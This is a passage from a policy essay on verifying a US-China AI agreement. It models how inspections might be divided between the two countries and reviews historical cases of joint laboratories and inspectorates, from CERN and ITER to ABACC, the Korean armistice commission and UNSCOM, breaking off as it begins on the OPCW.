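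Coverage of sites is the most visible issue. A register built from official sales records would capture most American chips but miss those smuggled into China. The research institute Epoch AI, in its collection *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI says American export rules generally permit. Inspectors who visited only Chinese territory would miss these rented chips.

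Closing the gap would put Beijing in the position of interwar Britain. An honest count of chips in China would show how many had come in illegally, and their serial numbers might lead American investigators to the sellers. Even a simple register, the least intrusive kind of verification, would help Washington enforce its export controls unless the inspectorate kept the details confidential.

Even under identical rules, inspectors may also get deeper access in one country than in the other. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so inspections in the United States would fall mainly on private companies with trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is more dangerous for a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant facilities in military hands, because inspectors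 may also learn about corruption or dissent. A right to interview any employee would therefore probably be riskier for Beijing than for Washington.

Timing matters because some verification methods will be ready before others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most technical methods needed years of research. Inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access. If one country's chips could report their own location and the other's could not, the second country would have foreign inspectors in its data centres while the first was monitored mostly electronically.

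Each country might also distrust verification tools made by the other. Scher and Thiergart describe a feature of Nvidia's chips that can run only software both parties have approved and hide the data from each of them. But Nvidia is American, and a tool made for its chips would miss much of China's hardware. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Beijing might also fear that an Nvidia tool had a back door, and Washington would have the same fear about a Huawei tool. Tests of models raise similar questions because whoever writes them decides which abilities count as dangerous. The Chinese researcher Dong Ting has already complained about American-made standards.

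An inspection report can also give one side an intelligence advantage without any leak, even if the laboratory follows a fair procedure and sends both governments the same report. American analysts could learn more from a routine report than Chinese analysts by combining it with satellite pictures and intercepted messages, or the other way round.

Finally, a finding of a violation could hurt one country more than the other. The United States and China can both veto action by the United Nations Security Council, so the punishment would probably be whatever the rival could impose by itself. Washington could cut off chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China could restrict exports of rare earths. Some Americans worry instead that their own country would be at a disadvantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a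 think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is slow to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The argument has some basis, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaching the 1987 missile treaty but did not leave the treaty until 2019.

### An example with twelve inspections

An example with illustrative numbers shows how an honest inspectorate could offend both governments. Suppose it can carry out 12 inspections a year and divides them in proportion to each country's compute, at 5 to 1, so that it makes 10 in the United States and 2 in China. Each inspection has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, independent of the others.

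If neither country is cheating, the chance of at least one false accusation is

United States: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent
China: 1 − 0.95^2 ≈ 10 per cent.

The inspectors apply one standard everywhere, yet they are four times as likely to falsely accuse the United States as China. After a few years, the record would probably look biased to an American senator. Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms, but they note that a higher false-alarm rate makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even though it complied.

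Now ignore false alarms and suppose that each government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is cheating. The inspectorate would catch a violation with probability d. After a clean report, the remaining chance of cheating is

0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation in the United States, a clean report still leaves China with about a 2 per cent doubt that the United States is complying. If they have only a 40 per cent chance in China, the United States is left with about a 13 per cent doubt about China. An uneven split of inspections could alone produce most of this difference. If a violation were spread over many data centres and each visit had a one-in-five chance of finding it, 10 visits would catch it 89 per cent of the time, but 2 visits would catch it only 36 per cent of the time.

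Washington would complain that it was accused too often, while Beijing would complain that it was still under suspicion after complying and passing every inspection. Greater initial suspicion would make this worse. An American official who initially put the chance that China was cheating at 50 per cent would still put it at about 38 per cent after a clean report. The official might then ask for more inspections in China, which Beijing would see as a penalty for having passed.

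### How much compute each country has

The ratio of 5 to 1 comes from Epoch AI's dataset of AI clusters, in which the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives the same shares. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, still cited them in September 2026 in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, where he argued that a CERN for AI would give middle powers more standing in verification.

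A newer estimate is more lopsided. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. The two estimates measure different things, since the earlier one adds up known clusters and the newer one tracks chips. Smuggling could also explain some of the difference between them. If the customs figures missed all smuggled chips, and these made up a third of China's total, China's share would rise to nearly 15 per cent and the ratio would return to about 5 to 1.

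The Chinese figures are weaker. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so much is hidden. An inspectorate that allocated visits using published figures would therefore make fewer visits to a country that concealed more.

A treaty that divided inspections by the number of data centres would give another answer. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. China would therefore get at most one visit in twelve, even though most of the American sites probably have nothing to do with frontier AI. Any fixed division would also soon be out of date, because new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

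### Why the remedies conflict

The obvious remedy is to make checking equal, which could mean the same number of visits, the same share of sites, or the same chance of finding a violation. The first two already conflict when one country has more sites. To compare the three rules, suppose, again with invented figures, that the United States has 50 large sites and China has 10, and that a cheating state hides its violation at one of its sites. A visit to that site always exposes an American violation but exposes a Chinese one only 40 per cent of the time, because Chinese managers tell inspectors less. The false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent.

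| How to divide 12 inspections | Inspections (US / China) | Share of sites visited | Chance of a false accusation | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to sites | 10 / 2 | 20% / 20% | 40% / 10% | 20% / 8% |
| Equal numbers | 6 / 6 | 12% / 60% | 26% / 26% | 12% / 24% |
| Equal detection | 8 / 4 | 16% / 40% | 34% / 19% | 16% / 16% |

Each rule for dividing inspections between the two countries would draw a different complaint. If inspectors visited the same number of sites in each country, Beijing would be only half as likely as Washington to learn of a violation. To give both governments the same chance, inspectors would have to visit a larger share of Chinese sites, because China is less open. Beijing would call that discrimination, though Washington would consider it common sense.

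The conflict does not depend on these particular figures. If one country makes n visits to a rival's N sites, and each visit to a site in violation detects the violation with probability q, the share of sites visited is n/N and the chance of detection is nq/N. Equal numbers of visits therefore give unequal shares when N differs between the countries, and equal shares give unequal chances of detection when q differs. Equal numbers would give equal chances of detection only if q happened to be five times as high in the country with five times as many sites.

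More money would not solve this, because an inspectorate that could afford to visit all 60 sites would have a 92 per cent chance of falsely accusing the United States at least once and a 40 per cent chance of falsely accusing China. A better approach would be to confirm every alarm with a second, independent check before reporting it. That would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25 per cent per inspection. With 10 inspections in the United States and 2 in China, the chances of a false accusation would fall to about 2.5 and 0.5 per cent. Real checks would not be fully independent, since a badly designed test can fail twice in the same way, and a guilty state could use the delay to hide evidence. Even so, confirming alarms would probably prevent more quarrels than any formula for dividing visits between the two countries.

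Starting checks in both countries at the same time conflicts with checking them equally deeply while their technology differs. If both waited until electronic monitoring worked on American and Chinese chips, the country that was behind could delay the whole agreement by working slowly. If both started at once with human inspectors, they would be treated equally, but each would have to expose more than it would with better tools. At some sites, that exposure could exceed the limit, τ_max.

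Reciprocal access, meaning the same rights of entry in both countries, has the advantage that each government must accept the same access it demands. This led American negotiators to demand less in the 1980s. But it would not expose the two sides equally. Chinese inspectors might learn little about American politics that isn't already public, but a great deal about how the leading American companies train their models. American inspectors might learn less about training methods, since DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers publish their model weights, and more about the Chinese state. Each government could sincerely believe that it was giving up more.

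Equal detection is the closest of the three rules in the table to what the agreement needs, because the chance of being caught deters cheating. But somebody would have to estimate how open each country was, and both governments would dispute the estimate. Anyone can count visits, so negotiators would probably settle on equal numbers of visits. They could then improve detection by letting each government choose which of the other's sites the inspectors visited. But the government with better satellites and spies would choose better, and if that was usually the United States, Beijing would see inspectors going to sites that American intelligence had identified.

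## Laboratories and checking programmes that rivals ran together

Rival governments have shared laboratories since the 1950s, and a few have sent their own specialists to check each other's nuclear work. None of the six cases below combined joint research with checking, so none is a direct precedent for a CERN-style laboratory that verifies an AI agreement. They are still the best evidence of what access rivals will grant and why they withdraw it.

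### CERN and Russia

The Soviet Union never joined CERN. In 1956 it and its allies founded a counterpart, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), at Dubna, north of Moscow, and within a few years the two laboratories were exchanging scientists. In 1967 CERN also made an agreement with the Soviet government to collaborate at Serpukhov, where the world's most powerful accelerator was about to start up. CERN supplied equipment for extracting and separating the beams, and its physicists got time on the machine in return.

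Particle physics of this kind gave neither side much help with weapons. CERN also had no reactors, which could have produced material for bombs. In a blog essay on CERN's origins, Seifert suggests that American officials backed the laboratory partly because one without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so it is weak evidence of American motives, though it is consistent with CERN's lack of reactors.

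After the Cold War, Russia became an observer at CERN, and Russian institutes built parts for the detectors. Belarus signed a cooperation agreement in 1994, and CERN gave a Belarusian factory an award in 2003 for its work on one of the detectors. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), CERN and JINR also ended each other's observer status, closed their scientific committees to each other's staff and cancelled their joint conferences.

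The final break took longer. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one party gives six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). In 2023 its council decided to let the agreements with Belarus and Russia lapse, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes, including several hundred from JINR, had worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. A CERN spokesman said in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* that the break affected fewer than 500 people. He estimated that about 90 other Russians had moved to institutes elsewhere and could continue, because the rule depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality.

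JINR was the exception. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the council kept its agreement with the institute, although the restrictions of March 2022 stayed in place. JINR is in Russia, but it is an international organisation with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. The council probably kept the agreement because of this separate legal status, which is one reason to found a joint AI laboratory by treaty instead of as a partnership between national institutes.

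Chatham House cites Russia's suspension as evidence that CERN's rules give some protection against the actions of individual states. Beijing could read the suspension as a warning, because Russia had no vote in the council that removed it and China has none there now. If a war over Taiwan led an AI laboratory's council to expel China, the laboratory would lose its access to Chinese data centres when Washington most wanted to know what was in them. An inspectorate has to keep members that behave badly, as the IAEA did when it kept Russia as a member during the war in Ukraine.

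### An institute for problems that both blocs shared

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had Americans and Soviets among its founders. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study problems with many interacting parts, such as a country's energy supply. The idea for the institute grew out of President Lyndon Johnson's policy of "bridge-building" towards the Soviet bloc. In IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, its first director, the American Howard Raiffa, recalls that Johnson proposed in 1966 that American and Soviet scientists work together on problems common to all advanced societies. Johnson excluded military and space matters. The founders took six years to agree on a charter, which they signed in London in October 1972.

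The institute studied energy, the environment and health, none of which required opening a secret site. Its members were scientific organisations such as national academies, not governments, which helped when relations worsened. The American government withdrew its funding in 1983, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* records that the Academy took over the American membership and paid for it with private donations for about a decade. Full government funding returned in 1992.

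The United States also wanted its funding to serve its own interests. According to a grant record copied by Grantome, a presidential decision of December 1989 called for IIASA to redirect its research towards issues of concern to the United States, especially global environmental change. In June 1991 the institute's council adopted a ten-year plan that the American committee for IIASA had helped to write. A research institute can survive this sort of pressure, since climate change was a worthwhile subject. But if an inspectorate changed its priorities to win back a major funder, the other side would have good reason to stop trusting it. Private donors could not make up for the loss of a government's support either, because they cannot give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

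### ITER

The United States and China govern one large scientific facility together. ITER, in southern France, is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could produce useful energy. The project grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States left in the late 1990s, when Congress would not pay for it, and returned in 2003, the year China joined. The two countries signed the founding treaty in 2006 with the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

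The European Union bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and every other member about 9 per cent. Members contribute mostly in kind, making components at home and shipping them to France. Most of a member's money therefore goes to its own companies, which makes the spending easier to defend in a national parliament. Each member also has access to the technology the project produces, so it gets a whole reactor design for part of the price.

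The ITER fusion project has been slow. Components made on different continents have to fit together, and some have needed major repairs. The reactor was supposed to start in 2016, but under the schedule announced in 2024 it will not begin research before 2034. The partnership has held up well despite political conflict between its members. The United States and China both stayed through their trade war, and Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, including a large ring magnet. The treaty probably helps, because no member could leave in the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost.

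ITER is good evidence that American and Chinese officials can sit on the same council and share a budget. But fusion reactors of this type are not weapons, and nobody has yet made money selling their electricity, so neither country gives up a military or commercial lead by sharing the design. ITER also does not inspect anything outside its own site, although China has a large fusion programme at home.

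Contributions in kind would also be harder for an AI laboratory. Engineers can test a magnet when it arrives, but neither government could easily rule out a back door in chips the other supplied.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials had also considered 75 and 100 kilotons, and van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, think the officials probably chose 150 because it would interfere least with the American weapons programme. The US Senate did not approve the treaty. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the Reagan administration described Soviet violations as "likely".

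This accusation depended on seismology. An explosion underground sends waves through the earth, and distant stations can estimate its size from the formula

M = A + B log q + β.

The yield of an underground nuclear test can be estimated from the equation M = A + B log₁₀ q + β, where M is the measured seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants fitted to earlier tests, and β corrects for the local rock. The American formula was based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries the waves better, so β is positive there. Leaving out β would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(β/B). With illustrative values of 0.3 for β and 0.8 for B, a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 356 kilotons.

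The Americans had seen this happen with their own 1965 test in Alaska, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* nevertheless argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction in 1977 to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and so made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear legal. Van der Vink and Paine reply that, with the best estimate of the correction, only a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, all within the expected random error. Even with an unbiased formula, a country that tested at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the limit about half the time.

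The Alaskan test suggests that van der Vink and Paine were right about the need for a correction. But nobody could determine the exact size of the correction without reliable data from Soviet explosions, and under the treaty the two countries would exchange such data only after ratifying it. Doubts about the measurements therefore kept senators from approving the treaty that would have provided the data to improve them.

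The Reagan administration preferred a different method, called CORRTEX. Specialists lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. By timing how quickly the cable shortens, they can calculate the yield without knowing how well distant rock carries waves. *Test ban compliance*, published in *Science*, argued against relying on seismology alone. However, CORRTEX requires foreigners to bring equipment very close to a nuclear weapon. Washington wanted to use it on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, according to a 1988 document on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

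In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle the dispute by exploding one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with each side measuring both. In June 1988 they also exchanged the data on past tests that they had been holding until ratification. The Nevada test was on 17 August and the Soviet one on 14 September. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) describes scientists, technicians and observers from each country working at the other's site and discussing the results together.

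The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The final rules use both seismic measurement and the cable method, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Because the rules use both methods, neither government had to accept that its own was wrong.

van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical. They argue that verification was mostly an excuse, and that successive American administrations delayed because they wanted to go on testing new weapons. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make this permanent, but Washington declined to join. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned against nuclear testing, so this isn't a neutral account. It does explain why the two countries could carry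 out about 500 tests in 14 years under a treaty whose verification was supposedly inadequate.

The experiment gave governments that already wanted a deal something to show doubtful senators, but it probably did not create the political will to ratify. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists.

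### The laboratory exchange between the United States and China

American and Chinese weapons scientists tried to build a similar relationship in the 1990s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces it to a Chinese visit in 1978 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. In 1990 China let five Americans visit Lop Nur, its nuclear test site, although it knew that three of them worked in or with intelligence. When Chinese scientists asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

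Hecker's visit to the Chinese weapons laboratories that October shows how little friendly access can reveal. His hosts were open and answered questions on sensitive subjects, but he did not know at the time that their organisation carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week. The test broke no agreement, and the hosts did not have to mention it.

The formal exchange began with a request from the State Department in July 1994. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it from the viewpoint of a manager at Sandia, which took part with two other American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. A civilian institute near Beijing also joined. Each side paid its own costs. Officials took no part in the exchanges, but six American government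 bodies supervised them, and the Chinese academy needed approval from its military superiors.

The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in mid-1998 of how to guard and track nuclear material. China supplied the building, the material and the instruments that measured it. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The two sides had worked out the technical specifications together, which made it easier for each to understand what the system could do. But the project was meant to help China protect its own material, so it gave the Americans no right to check any Chinese declaration.

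Washington limited the early work to nuclear security and arms control, which excluded weapons design and most of the basic science that the Chinese wanted to study. Hecker later learned that only about 100 of the Chinese academy's 20,000 employees worked on the security of nuclear material and related subjects, so the exchange offered little to the rest. He had hoped that easier scientific projects would build enough trust for sensitive ones.

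The Chinese also had limits. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries record the seismic waves from mining explosions, to make them easier to tell apart from nuclear tests. The academy said that this was not its kind of work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the recordings might help outsiders calculate the yields of past tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged this kind of information in 1988, but China had tested far less often than either and had more to lose from revealing the little it had learned. Both countries still signed the treaty on a complete test ban in 1996, although their positions on verification had looked irreconcilable when talks began in 1994 (Medeiros 2001).

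An espionage scandal ended the exchange. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, one of the most advanced American warheads. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox, formed in 1998 to investigate the loss of missile and space technology, extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen warhead designs. Newspapers reported the story in early 1999. Los Alamos dismissed the scientist Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors kept him in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

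Livermore rejected the suggestion that its scientists had talked freely to the Chinese. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), it described elaborate controls in place from the beginning. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained American secrets by espionage and had probably used them to speed up its work. But the informant had come forward before the exchange held its first workshop, so the exchange can hardly have been the source of the leak. By Hecker's account, the panel also said that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable and wanted a separate assessment of them.

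American officials now discouraged contact, and China cut off the Energy Department's laboratories. When both sides considered starting again in 2003, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials were willing to write that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The Obama administration did not provide the letter either, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange. The dispute was partly about honour, because many Chinese people had come to believe that their weapons pioneers were thieves.

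Civilian cooperation recovered. The Pacific Forum lists a second demonstration of nuclear security equipment in 2005. In 2011 the two governments signed the US Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* on a nuclear security centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016.

Hecker defends a programme he helped to create, but he also supplies the best argument against it. He thinks that Chinese visitors wanted above all to learn how American laboratories organised research, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy on similar lines. Locking up documents could not have prevented this. Chinese staff at a joint AI laboratory would learn the same things through their daily work, and American opponents would probably worry more about China learning how to run a frontier laboratory than about it obtaining any single model.

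### ABACC

Argentina and Brazil went further than any other pair of rivals by inspecting each other permanently. In the 1970s and 1980s, each built uranium enrichment plants that the other knew little about, and neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Relations improved after military rule ended in both countries, and in the late 1980s each president visited the other country's formerly secret plants. In 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro.

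Argentine inspectors check Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them work for nuclear organisations in their own country and join ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, for particular missions, so they know nuclear plants first-hand. Each government appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, and the top administrative post alternates between an Argentine and a Brazilian. Argentina trusts the inspections in Brazil because its own people carry them out, and Brazil accepts them because it has the same right in Argentina, so inspectors are not expected to be indifferent to their own country's interests.

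Other countries could not be sure that Brazil and Argentina would report each other, so the IAEA also inspects both, under an agreement that dates from 1991. The worst dispute so far was with the IAEA in 2004, when Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology, and the IAEA wanted to see more. Under a compromise, inspectors got a better view of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges stayed hidden. ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, survived the dispute and still operates.

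The design partly resembles the draft treaty from MIRI, which would put an American and a Chinese inspector at every large training run. But Argentina and Brazil had an easier task because neither had built a bomb, neither was far ahead of the other, and both governments had largely lost interest in competing by the time they founded the agency. ABACC shows that cross-inspection can keep a rivalry from coming back, but it is much weaker evidence that cross-inspection could restrain two countries that are still racing.

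### Reading the cases together

IIASA, ITER and CERN's work with Dubna all support the view that shared research can survive rivalry when the subject has little military value. Even then cooperation can end, as it did when CERN's council ended cooperation with Russia to condemn a war rather than to protect secrets. Frontier AI is a harder case because both countries' armed forces want it. A laboratory could confine itself to the parts of AI research that neither military cares about, which would be the most like particle physics, but it would then learn little about the models it was supposed to judge.

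Joint work on verification tools probably helps governments that want an agreement to reach one, and does much less for governments that don't. In the two successes, the 1988 experiment and ABACC, the rivals did the measuring themselves, but the politics had already changed, with Gorbachev's rise in Moscow and the end of military rule in South America. American and Chinese scientists also built a system together, but their exchange collapsed within a year of the demonstration. They had no treaty to apply the system to, and few politicians in Washington were ready to defend the joint work.

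Six cases are also very few. The United States and China are both members of ITER, and China joined IIASA in 2002, but only the laboratory exchange was between the two countries alone. The sample is also skewed towards programmes that started, because those that never did leave less of a record. The most important programme that never started is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, do its own research and inspect every country for secret work, which is close to what a verifying AI laboratory would do. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it expected America's friends to control the authority and partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was running. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese government bodies without special clearance,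 so there is no joint American and Chinese space station to assess.

The 1988 experiment is the easiest of the cases to copy. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also draw on past cooperation and consider how the two countries might develop verification tools that both trust. Each country could, for example, train a model on its own soil and record under seal how much computation it used. Visitors from the other country would estimate the figure with their own methods, and the two sides would then open the record and compare. They could use old chips and a model of no commercial interest, so the visitors would learn little of value. If the two figures differed, the specialists could look for the cause before either side had accused the other of cheating.

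## International inspectors accused of taking sides

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, so neither government had to take an outsider's word. Most inspection systems do rely on outsiders, and governments have repeatedly accused those inspectors of working for an enemy. The accusation was largely true in Iraq, but elsewhere it mostly gave the accuser a way to keep inspectors out or escape a limit it no longer wanted. An AI treaty could include rules against real bias, but they wouldn't stop a government that wants an excuse from making the accusation anyway.

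### A commission of neutrals in Korea

The only inspection body created specifically to stand between American and Chinese forces dates from the Korean War. General Mark Clark signed the July 1953 armistice for the American-led United Nations Command, and Peng Dehuai signed for the Chinese troops fighting alongside North Korea. According to a United Nations document from that summer, neither side could bring in reinforcements, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons or ammunition, except to replace what wore out, piece for piece.

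The Korean armistice set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that both sides obeyed its terms. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while the Chinese and North Koreans nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its forces had not fought in Korea, so Poland and Czechoslovakia qualified even though they belonged to the Soviet bloc.

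The armistice text, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, gave the commission's inspection teams complete freedom of movement in the demilitarised zone between the two armies. Outside the zone, teams were stationed at ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and could go elsewhere only to investigate a reported violation. Under a rule quoted in Jonsson's study of the commission, their findings went to a separate armistice commission run by the two sides, which passed them on to the opposing commanders.

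With two votes on each side, the neutrals could rarely agree that anybody had broken the rules. The United Nations Command accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North and spying in the South. There was good evidence of obstruction. The Swiss and Swedish members made similar complaints. A North Korean pilot who defected with his jet fighter in September 1953 also said the North had brought in aircraft after the armistice. The northern side denied cheating and accused the Americans of abusing the replacement rule to import new weapons.

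South Korea's government wanted the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors gone, and demonstrators tried to storm their quarters. Switzerland and Sweden soon asked for the commission to be cut back or closed. In June 1956 the United Nations Command ended inspections in the South, and the teams in both halves of the country withdrew to the demilitarised zone. A year later the Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the ban on new weapons, and by early 1958 the United States had nuclear weapons in South Korea.

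The American complaint was therefore probably justified, but it was also convenient for Washington, which wanted to modernise its forces in the South. The complaint was easy to predict because each side had friends on the commission, which could act only by agreement. Argentina and Brazil avoided this problem at ABACC, where each country's inspectors see the other's sites. An AI verifier with American and Chinese inspectors should let each country's inspectors report separately when they disagree. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a political quarrel between the two countries could stop every large training run.

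### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. A Special Commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for checking that Iraq complied, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The commission also depended on the United States for intelligence. Even so, it did a great deal of honest work, and by the end it had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported.

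Iraq's security services hid weapons and documents and moved them before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began listening to the services' radios. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders were worried about what would happen if the Iraqis searched the inspectors. The inspectors were also collecting more recordings than they could process.

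Iraq had long called the inspectors American spies. In January 1999, the Washington Post reported that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had obtained what he considered convincing evidence for part of the charge (Gellman, 1999). According to Annan's confidants, UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership, and Washington had used the results in its efforts to undermine the regime. Annan's spokesman replied that he had "no evidence of any kind" of this, in remarks archived by the Global Policy Forum. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who ran UNSCOM, denied the allegation outright.

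American officials then conceded, by the Arms Control Association's account, that the United States had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts that concerned disarmament and had kept the rest. They blamed Iraq, saying that the institutions that guarded its illegal weapons also guarded the regime. This defence has some merit, since nobody can intercept only the conversations about missiles. But by helping a UN inspectorate, Washington still got intelligence on a government it wanted to overthrow.

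A more damaging report followed in March 1999, when the Washington Post described another American eavesdropping operation, which the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes from the first. American intelligence had reportedly run it without UNSCOM's knowledge to collect information unrelated to banned weapons. The White House would not comment directly. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all said they had known nothing about it. If the report was right, the honesty of UNSCOM's leaders could not have prevented the abuse, because they did not know what was in their own equipment.

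Inspections had already stopped when the spying stories appeared in January 1999, but the stories made them much harder to restart. Iraq had suspended cooperation in the autumn of 1998. On 15 December Butler reported that it was still not cooperating fully, his inspectors left, and American and British aircraft began bombing the next day. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) reported that officials and diplomats at the UN doubted the inspection system would survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. China, Russia and France insisted on a new agency, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and Butler left in June 1999.

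The Security Council created the new agency, UNMOVIC, that December, with China, Russia, France and Malaysia abstaining. Inspectors became UN employees with a duty to take no instructions from governments. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenues, so no donor could threaten to withdraw its money, though this arrangement would be harder to apply to a superpower than to a defeated country. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously run the IAEA, took tips from national intelligence services but insisted that nothing go back to them.

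These changes answered Iraq's complaint fairly well, yet Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It let the inspectors in in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Over the next four months they carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though Blix reported that Iraq had left important questions unanswered. Vice-President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that the return of inspectors would give no assurance of Iraqi compliance. The United States invaded in March 2003. An American search team under Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles in 1991.

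UNMOVIC's independent staff therefore did not make Washington more willing to believe a reassuring report. China might learn from UNSCOM to distrust inspectors who rely on American intelligence. UNMOVIC gives it another reason for doubt, because a country could pass inspection and still be punished if Washington trusted its own sources more.

### A vote to let chemical weapons inspectors name the culprit

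The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The United States and China both belong to it and accept its inspections. In China, its inspectors visit chemical plants and watch Japan destroy shells that the Japanese army abandoned there in the Second World War. This routine work causes little trouble, partly because members agreed on the rules before joining.

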